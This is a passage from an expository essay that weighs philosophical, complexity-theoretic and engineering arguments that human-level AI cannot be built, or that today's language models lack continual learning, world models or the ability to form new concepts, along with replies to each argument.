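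Critics who make the *robot reply* accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it a body with a camera and arms. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and that some of the symbols he handed out would now move the robot's arms without his knowing it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that even if a man shuffling paper inside a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and things, it doesn't follow that every link is. Many philosophers at the time were coming to think that words get their meaning from causal connections with the world. If they are right, a robot's symbols could have meaning. Searle, who tied meaning to consciousness, was not persuaded.

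### Behaving as if one understands

Searle assumes in his story that the room's answers are perfect, so the story gives no reason to doubt that a computer could produce such answers. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He even agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational to credit it with a mind until one learned that it was running a program.

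Searle supposes that a program could pass a full test of conversation. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defends Searle against the systems reply, doubts that anything could pass such a test without drawing on abilities to sense and move. His doubt is about performance, and the Chinese room does not support it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, natural selection could not have favoured the one that understood, because predators, mates and fellow tribe members could not have told them apart. Searle could answer that evolution produced understanding because brains happen to work that way, even if another mechanism could have produced the same behaviour.

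### Dreyfus on bodies and background

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, doubted what Searle granted. In the late 1950s the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report for RAND, an American research institute, that such predictions would fail. He was right about the dates, but machines eventually did both.

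Dreyfus was attacking the old idea that knowledge consists of rules. The University of Houston lecture notes *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) trace this idea to Socrates, who thought that anyone who understood piety must know the rules that separate pious acts from impious ones. Nobody he questioned could state them, and Plato concluded that people know the rules without being aware of it. Early AI researchers likewise assumed that intelligent behaviour follows hidden rules, which they could discover and program.

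Drawing on Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein, Dreyfus held that most skills have no such rules to discover. A driver might follow the rule "brake when the light turns amber", but not with a lorry close behind, unless the lorry is already slowing. A rule that covers these exceptions has exceptions of its own, and the driver needs another rule to know which of them matter now. People escape this regress because they usually just see what matters. On Dreyfus's account, they can do this because they have bodies that can get hurt and tired, and have grown up among other people's habits. He thought they don't need an inner description of all this. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* quotes the line that the meaningful things people live among "are not a model of the world stored in our mind or brain".

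This argument has held up well as a criticism of hand-written rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) applies it to Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story whose blade slides between the bones of an ox. No list of "if–then" rules could cover every combination of wrist angle, force and bone. But the paper also notes that robots have become more dexterous through imitation and extensive trial and error, so a skill doesn't have to be written down for a machine to acquire it.

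Today's models also avoid the regress. As *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) explains, the attention step in a transformer can pick out the relevant parts of a text without rules for each context. The paper still objects that the network calculates relevance as closeness between lists of numbers, while things are relevant to a person because the person cares about them. But if the calculation selects the same things, this difference would not affect what the machine does. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that it does, and that models state falsehoods fluently because they reproduce the relations between words without living in the world the words are about. If so, the fault would be hard to train away, which researchers can test.

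In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted programs that manipulate symbols with networks modelled on the brain, which learn from examples. They were more hopeful about networks, but saw a problem in how networks generalise. They argued that any set of examples resembles new cases in countless ways, so a network will generalise as a person would only if it shares the human sense of which resemblances matter. They thought this required human needs, desires and a humanlike body. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus still held that view and thought that modelling such a body was a hopelessly large task.

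The best reply is that a network can pick up much of this sense second-hand. People with bodies have written billions of pages that record what they notice and care about, and a model that predicts those pages well has to reflect it. Robots can supply some of the rest. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes OpenVLA and pi-0, models that learn from recorded robot movements paired with images and instructions, as a real advance on learning from text alone. It also presents a stronger view, that a body's limits and its need for energy are part of what intelligence is. Someone who holds that view could deny that a disembodied machine was intelligent even if it could do every job, but they would be using the word differently from Chalmers, who defines intelligence by behaviour.

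### Performance or only understanding

Lucas's argument, if sound, would limit what machines can do, but would hardly affect their usefulness at work. Lucas allowed that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though never all of it, and conceded that the question a machine fails on is "niggling, even trivial". He also allowed that a complex enough machine might begin to have a mind of its own, in which case he would stop calling it a machine. Penrose's version would rule out much more, because he thought that people use the same non-computable understanding throughout mathematics and in ordinary conversation. But it would apply only to computers, not to a device built to use the same physics as the brain.

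Searle argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. When he asked himself whether a machine could think, he answered "obviously, yes", because he regarded brains as machines. His argument does not limit how well machines can perform, so a takeoff, which depends only on what they can do, could happen even if he was right.

Dreyfus's critique bears most directly on whether anyone can build general AI. It was a good reason to expect that programs made of hand-written rules would never reach human flexibility. It applies to systems that learn only if they cannot acquire a human sense of what matters from text, images and practice in the world. If they can acquire that sense even though nothing matters to them, they lack subjective experience, but their performance need not suffer.

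## The case that human-level AI cannot be engineered or learned

Penrose believed that the brain does something no computer could simulate. But someone might think that the brain is an ordinary physical system and still deny that anyone will ever build a machine to match it. The mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defend this view in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument in eight steps, which reduce to five:

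1. To engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, people would have to write software that emulates the human mind and brain.
2. To write that software, they would need a mathematical model that predicts how the mind and brain behave.
3. The human brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough for this purpose.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

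### What makes a system complex

A mechanical clock is complicated, but its maker can predict what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith call this a "logic system". Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) lists the seven features that make a system complex in their sense. A complex system gains and loses parts, the parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Outside energy keeps it from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and small differences grow into large ones. It is also "non-ergodic", which means roughly that averages can't be used to predict what will happen in a particular case.

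*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares any computer imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, because both can reproduce the real thing only in part. Forecasters do quite well for tomorrow, but nobody can predict whether it will be raining on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) explain non-ergodic processes in *Why machines will still not rule the world* with a gamble borrowed from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a typical player has about 0.5% of the original stake left, but a few very lucky players raise the average to about 130 times the stake.

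Training reduces a neural network's average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees similar results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. In a conversation, for instance, each remark changes the context and may change what the speakers want, so past conversations are not a fair sample of future ones. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they concluded that neither hand-written nor learned models could master human dialogue in general, though machines might manage it on restricted topics.

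That conclusion looks much weaker now that GPT-4.5 has passed as human in a test of ordinary conversation. The test was too short to cover every kind of conversation, but it wasn't limited to a narrow topic.

### Whether engineers need to model the brain

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, rejects the premise that engineers must emulate the brain. He thinks simulation, which only has to get the same results, is enough for general AI. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He adds that there is no generic brain to copy, since people differ in intelligence, and that a machine only has to come within the human range.

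Simon makes a related point about hurricanes. Meteorologists can't predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build a model hurricane that does the kinds of things hurricanes do. Similarly, nobody may ever predict every choice a person makes, but a machine could still have the same general kind of intelligence. In the 1980s musicians made music with the SP-1200, a drum machine that couldn't reproduce all the subtleties of a human drummer's timing.

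Rapaport is willing to suppose that the brain is a complex system, but he asks whether thinking has to be one too. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to predict. If this is part of the definition, Landgrebe and Smith can't show that the brain is complex without first showing that nobody can model it that well.

Rapaport distinguishes two readings of the premise that such modelling is impossible. It may mean that nobody knows how to do it yet, or that no possible mathematics could do it. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, which they compare to Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But that result was proved by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, which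 often refers to "existing" mathematics and cites physicists who doubted that a sufficiently great advance was possible. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. For example, they want a self-driving car to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. They have denied that their argument depends on perfection, and the definition that Simon quotes from the book supports them. A model is "adequate" if its errors don't matter for its purpose. This standard is sensible, but it means they have to show which purposes require a model that nobody can build.

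Simon argues that ordinary human life doesn't require mastering complex systems. People don't know what the weather will be in a month, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. They also misjudge elections, lose money on shares and offend their friends by accident. They seem to muddle through with rules of thumb and rough statistics, and a machine may be able to do the same. This is the most damaging objection, because it doesn't depend on any future advance in mathematics.

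### The replies of October 2026

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections in their 2026 essay. One relies on a theorem that even a simple kind of neural network, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem alone doesn't show that training would find that network. The theorem also assumes a fixed function, whereas they think that what counts as a good response keeps changing.

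The other objection appeals to the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. Defenders of the impossibility case reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that applying it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the brain's surroundings. Nobody could measure all of that. But Chalmers's argument requires only an approximate emulation, and nobody has shown that to be infeasible.

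They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open, changing environment. The original brain would not predict it either, so a simulated doctor who was as unsure about the future as a real one would still be a doctor.

In their replies, Landgrebe and Smith also now say that their thesis is compatible with the brain being simulable in principle. They deny only that anyone could obtain the necessary models in practice, but they still conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A practical obstacle, however large, is weaker support for "never" than a proof would be.

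People who make this case respond to high scores on AI tests by pointing to audits that found faulty questions and leaked answers. They also argue that a test is a fixed sample, so it can't show how a system will perform once conditions change. They concede that bad tests don't show that the systems lack ability.

### Whether learning avoids the problem

Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as a model, an "implicit" one, even though nobody writes down equations for translating a letter or recognising a face before training it. In their view, training only appears to avoid the need for a model of the mind, and they expect the network to fail when the world differs from its training data.

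Their argument shows at most that such a network isn't guaranteed to work in new cases. It may still work well in most of them. The difficulty is also greatest for a system whose weights never change. A system that keeps learning could adjust as conditions changed, though perhaps not fast enough.

People face the same difficulty, because everything a brain has learned comes from its own past or its ancestors' past. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can still respond well to a new situation without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But they don't think anything non-physical is responsible, so some physical mechanism must make it possible. If evolution and experience can produce habits of thought that carry over to new situations, training might produce them too. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain what brains do that trained networks can't.

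Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will fail if developers keep renewing their tests with material no model has seen, because the training data will lack the right sequences of words or symbols. Language models have already proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so no training text can have contained those proofs. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a playground or a negotiation. That reply would be reasonable, but it would limit their prediction to open-ended situations.

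### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume that human thought is computation, and say they have proved that learning to reproduce it from data would take an impossible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a question with an answer. The data contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within a fixed length limit that responds to new situations as a person might.

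The standard for success is very low. Suppose that every situation allows 1,000 responses and that 10 of them are human-like. A random choice is human-like 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. In symbols, it must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is the program's response to situation s, B is the set of possible responses, and B_s is the set of human-like ones. The length of the description that the situations need is measured by n. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method may sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

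Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps finishes in 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or about 40 trillion years on a computer running a billion steps a second. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would provide fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists generally believe have none.

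Their proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw as many examples as they like, each of them a string of n binary digits with the label 0 or 1. The puzzle comes with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which. This sounds easy, but it follows from a proof that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable. The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction:

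1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its examples to this method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does. With enough repetitions, this answer is very likely to be right.
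5. This would be a fast way to solve an intractable puzzle, so the method supposed at the start can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They regard today's systems as "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them carefully. They think the same applies to a single broad ability such as language or reasoning.

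### What the proof assumes about the data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof fails when it treats the puzzle's strings and labels as human behaviour. A method might learn very well from what people do and still fail on arbitrary strings. If AI-by-Learning covers every distribution that a computer could quickly generate, the proof works, but the problem no longer has any special connection to people. The proof then shows that some patterns are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If the problem covers only human behaviour, nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to it.

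Some patterns are easy to compute but hard to learn. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input by a fixed procedure that any computer can run, but nobody can learn to predict its output just by studying examples. The theorem applies to human behaviour only if that behaviour contains enough patterns of this kind.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things computers already do. It would apply equally to photographs and their labels, so it would imply that no program could learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, the collection on which AlexNet succeeded in 2012. It would even imply that no program could learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

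These tasks are learnable because their data have structure. Photographs contain edges and objects, and human chess moves obey the rules of chess. A learning method can also have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. AlexNet, for example, is designed to look for the same shapes everywhere in a picture. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable bias exists for human behaviour as a whole, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

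Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make Dr Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that clean data make the task easier, but having to succeed on every possible pattern makes it harder.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard patterns after all. Guerzhoy doubts this would work. If the examples include the written steps, the pattern may become easy to learn. If they leave out something essential, such as a secret key for encrypting messages, learning the pattern is hopeless but of little interest. Another person couldn't predict those messages either, so a machine that failed to would be no less flexible than a person.

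A successful repair would also need an exact mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not to have shown that it is learnable.

Existing language models are evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. A language model that continues a page of text chooses words a person might have written far more often than a random choice would. Continuing text is a narrow kind of behaviour, but a page of text is not a trivially simple situation.

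### Children, evolution and the theorem

If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn. Within a few years they come to behave like the people around them, from far fewer examples than Dr Ingenia can collect. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution has shaped the brain a child starts with, but the theorem covers every learning method, including one that starts with a newborn's brain design.

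It would also be an awkward result for cognitive science. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a common assumption, which van Rooij has helped to develop, that people only have abilities that a limited brain could exercise in a realistic time. If learning is one of those abilities, human behaviour can't be too hard for every realistic learner to learn.

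More fundamentally, the theorem can't apply to human behaviour alone. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves as people do, and they allow it to be a fast one. A "learning method" that ignored its examples and printed that program would solve the human case immediately. Nobody has such a method, and finding it could be extremely hard. But the theorem only shows that no single method works for all patterns, not how hard it is to find one that works for people.

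Evolution produced human intelligence without solving Dr Ingenia's problem. It had no examples of human behaviour to match, and kept whatever survived and reproduced. Engineers don't have to solve the problem either, because the theorem concerns resemblance to people, and a general AI only needs to be able to do what people can do. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games, and a general AI could similarly do a person's job in ways that no person would.

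### What it would take to rule out real systems

Real AI systems are approximate and learn from highly structured data. To rule out general AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to name a task that people can do and show how accurate a model the task requires. They would then have to prove that no learned approximation could be that accurate, even in a system that kept learning. They would also have to explain how the brain does the task without such a model.

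Van Rooij and colleagues would have to define exactly what counts as success at human tasks and prove that unlearnable patterns are common enough in those tasks to matter, whatever inductive bias the learner has. They would also have to estimate how much computation is needed for situations of the limited length that people deal with. The theorem gives no such estimate, because intractability describes how the work grows as situations become longer without limit.

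## The case that today's AI designs lack something thought needs

Many critics of current AI accept that a machine could learn to be as flexible as a person, but doubt that a language model could. They think a network that learns mainly by predicting text, and then stops learning, lacks something that thinking requires, though they disagree about what. Engineers may be able to add the missing part to the present design. If they need a different design instead, nobody can say when they will find one.

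### Learning that lasts

A new employee is usually much more useful after a year because they have learned a lot on the job. A language model in the same job doesn't improve this way, since its weights stay fixed while people use it. Its developers could keep training it on each day's work, but new lessons tend to wipe out old ones, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

Training on a new subject can make a model lose old abilities because the same weights serve many abilities at once. If a model trains only on tax law, the training program adjusts each weight to reduce errors on tax law, without measuring the effect on the model's French. In pretraining, French text keeps appearing among the other material, so the program keeps correcting the model's errors in French.

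*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to words that rarely appear in the new text. Each training step lowers the probability of every word except the one that came next, so a word that never appears only gets pushed down. The standard training algorithm enlarges these small, steady pushes. Damping them during training removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in every setting where training was stable, while repairing the affected weights afterwards reversed less than 5%.

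O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught small language models 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When each lesson simply repeated a fact, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts. When each lesson used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and consequences, it answered 46%. Retention depended on how the model learned the *later* facts, so the forgetting didn't come from having learned the early ones badly. The lost facts also left traces, since models that failed every question about a fact usually still gave the sentence stating it a higher probability than they had before the lesson.

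Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey remedies for forgetting in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Developers can mix old material into the new training data, penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or reserve parts of the network for particular tasks. Mixing in a little of the original text has worked well for models of up to 10 billion weights when the new material was another large body of text. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on existing texts, because the model trains on its own outputs and so stays closer to what it already does. But Genewein and colleagues still count continual learning among the clear practical limitations of today's models.

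In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model examined its failures on mathematics problems, found a pattern in its network that separated finished answers from ones that ran out of room, and weakened that pattern. It then scored 6.6 percentage points higher on 490 new problems. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see this as a major turning point. It may be, but the edit fixed a fault in how the model answered and didn't teach it a new subject.

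Much recent work leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives it more information to read. A long context lets it read the whole history of a project at once, and an external memory stores notes for later retrieval. O'Neill and colleagues' original model answered 91% of questions when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though under more generous marking. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights saved a rule after a failure and looked it up on later attempts. This raised its score from 0.064 to 0.170, where 1 is perfect. With notes from a stronger model's work, it reached 0.289.

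Notes can replace much of what an employee learns, such as procedures, names and what a client said last month, but they work less well for skill. Saved notes are a kind of written rule, so they share the weakness Dreyfus saw in hand-written programs. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is about to get worse without being able to write down how to tell. The software also has to find the right note each time, and the model retains nothing from earlier readings of it.

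### Learning from a few examples

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and learns to talk long before then. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many as the child hears by 13.

One common answer is that evolution did most of the child's learning in advance. This is partly right, but the human genome contains about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, far too little space for the contents of a library. Evolution must mostly have supplied a very good way of learning, which suggests that much more efficient methods than today's exist.

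Since 2023 the BabyLM competition has challenged teams to train language models on no more than 100 million words. On one test of grammar, the best entry in the first year did about as well as a model trained on two trillion tokens. But the entry didn't acquire the larger model's knowledge of the world, and grammar is probably among the easier things to learn from a small amount of text.

A fully trained model can also learn quickly from examples in its prompt, though it doesn't keep what it learns. If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, learning from the prompt is the fairer comparison with an adult picking up a new task.

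Inefficient learning need not prevent general AI if there is enough data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that good human text will run out later this decade, and models that train repeatedly on their own raw output can get worse. But a model can first use extra computation to improve its answers by searching and checking, then train on the improved answers, much as AlphaGo Zero did. This works best where a computer can check the answers. It helps less with a rare disease that has 40 known patients, though a good doctor can still learn something from each of them.

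### Predicting the world instead of text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the comparison with children leaves out most of the data they learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, at least as much as all the text a large language model trains on. He argues that children learn by watching how objects move, fall and break, and that text leaves most of this out because everyone already knows it. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason well, so vision can't be essential.

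LeCun thinks today's AI designs lack a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, and in particular what would happen if the agent did one thing rather than another. A person can use one to predict that a full cup will spill if they pick it up carelessly.

He has also argued that predicting one word after another is inherently unreliable. Suppose each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the answer can never get back on course. An answer of *n* words then stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, this is 37% for 100 words and under 1% for 500. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because today's models often notice and correct mistakes in their working.

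In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun set out his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another network predicts the corresponding list for the hidden part, and training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the real one. The system doesn't have to predict individual pixels, so it can ignore details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The training method has to prevent the summary from always being the same, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. To plan, the system predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the one that leads closest to its goal.

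In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested this idea with a system called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from only 62 hours of recorded robot movements. It could control robot arms in laboratories it had not seen, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and move them. This is a good result for so little practice with robots, but still a long way from general AI. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to develop the approach at his own company.

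Language models may also form world models without anyone designing them to. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that its internal activity recorded which pieces were where, and when they altered this record, its next move changed to suit the altered board. In a less encouraging 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on New York taxi routes until it gave almost perfect directions, but the map its answers implied contained streets that don't exist. When they closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

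Prediction can therefore produce a real model of the world, a patchy one, or something in between. Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical reason not to give up on prediction. An ideal predictor of everything an agent observes, combined with a planner, would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence. Nobody can build the ideal version, and they say that such arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. But these arguments still count against LeCun's stronger claim that this approach is a dead end.

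### Combining known parts in new ways

Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". In a 1988 article, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument on this ability, which they called *systematicity*. They explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can be rearranged by rules. A neural network might learn to handle one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network that always handled both would just be a way of running a system of symbols and rules.

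The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested this in experiments. In one, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it produced 1110. A person would have seen that the task was copying. The network had learned what to do with each digit separately, and none of its training examples had a 1 in the last place. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found a similar failure in more modern networks. A network that had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" almost always failed at "jump twice".

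Lake and Baroni themselves provided the main reply in 2023, when they showed that the network's training had been more of an obstacle than its design. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small puzzles in which the meanings of the words kept changing, so the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to get better at working out new words and combining them. On puzzles with invented words it then did about as well as people, who got about 80% right. It still failed when the answers were longer than any it had practised.

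By late 2026 it had become implausible that such networks could never combine ideas in new ways. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) mentions that AI models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and to a construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow break down in finite time. Work like this combines many known steps in a new order.

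Marcus can still fairly point out that many of today's systems write and run a program when they need to follow a rule exactly. He regards such hybrids of networks and symbols as what he had been recommending. He may deserve credit for this, but a system that copies 1111 correctly by running a program has still copied it correctly.

### Forming new concepts

New combinations still use existing concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that current AI can't produce new ones. They call this limit the *abstraction barrier*. People noticed that pushing a cart and throwing a stone have something in common, and eventually developed the concept of force from it. A language model gets the word "force" ready-made, together with millions of examples of its use.

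In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner argues that physical processes don't come divided into symbols. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 or a 0 only because somebody decided where 0 ends and 1 begins, and he thinks only an agent with experiences can decide this. If so, computation always depends on concepts that come from outside it. Lerchner's main conclusion is that AI can't be conscious. Extending this to a limit on what AI can do requires the further claim that only a conscious agent can find useful new ways of dividing up the world. That claim is hard to reconcile with AlexNet, which found its own ways of dividing up photographs, although people supplied the labels.

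Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual amount of text, but the text contains only what people knew before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. This seems right, but no single person could have done so either. As they note, it took a whole society a very long time.

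*Introducing talkie*, which presents a "vintage" model, quotes a fairer question from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have started to train models of this kind. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a very small one on text from which he had tried to remove all Sun-centred astronomy. Between 4% and 8% of its outputs mentioned the Earth moving, but it never developed a coherent theory. A version trained on no astronomy mentioned the Earth moving more often than one trained on the old astronomers, so the idea probably didn't come from reasoning about the planets.

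Such experiments are hard to interpret. Old text is scarce, and *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model that started from only 22 billion tokens of it, hundreds of times fewer than Llama 3 was trained on. Its developer then trained it to explain observations that 19th-century physics couldn't account for, such as the photoelectric effect. But somebody who knew the later physics had already picked out the observations that mattered. Later knowledge can also leak into the training text, for instance through a modern editor's footnote. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that models of this kind mostly kept to their cutoff dates, but couldn't rule out leaks.

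The AI researcher Tom Zahavy argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but can't make the leap to new basic assumptions. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested part of that leap and found that several models could abandon their usual answer when the stated conditions excluded it. It remains open whether a model could come up with the conditions itself. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a fairly small model had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in new terms, as Einstein's did with Lorentz's equations. It was right 87% of the time when it could recognise the episode from the names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the names were disguised.

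AI models can also find it hard to put aside old concepts. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had three leading models reason within Aristotle's physics. They succeeded in 6 of 15 trials, and in the others they slipped back into Newton's ideas. People have similar trouble dropping a familiar way of thinking, as when students learning Newton's physics keep assuming, like Aristotle, that a moving object needs something to push it.

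A new idea also has to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues consider plausible statements that were not in a model's training data. If a fraction γ of those it produces are true, it should make γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. If a tenth are true, for example, that is one discovery for every nine falsehoods. A more cautious model makes more discoveries per falsehood but stays closer to what people already know. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments, models produced some chemical formulas and DNA changes that matched results from after their training data ended. These were new facts expressed in existing concepts, but new concepts need checking too.

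A computer can check a proof by itself, but testing a claim about nature usually requires an experiment. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that systems may have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them by acting on the physical world. Human scientists also depend on experiments, so this doesn't put machines at a special disadvantage. It mainly affects how fast they could advance, because faster hardware doesn't speed up a chemical reaction.

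Most people never invent a concept like force, so a system could match a typical person without being able to invent one. Genewein and colleagues therefore list the abstraction barrier among the obstacles between general AI and superintelligence. The barrier would matter sooner if it also applied to smaller concepts. People form these all the time, such as a shop assistant's sense of a certain kind of difficult customer, and a machine that couldn't do this would struggle in an unfamiliar job.

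### Additions or a new method

Genewein and colleagues agree with the critics that scaling up the original recipe won't be enough. They describe a fairly broad consensus that even today's extended version falls short of general AI. But they think the present design might get there "more through the addition of components" than through replacement. These additions include continual learning, much longer working memory, and more training for agents in environments that respond to their actions. Large groups of researchers are already working on all of these with the biggest models.

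They use "a real change of method" to mean something like a completely new kind of network or a new way of training it. Possible examples are hardware that imitates the brain's electrical spikes, or training that starts with reinforcement learning instead of with text. Such a change might greatly reduce the data or energy that AI needs. They don't predict when one will come.

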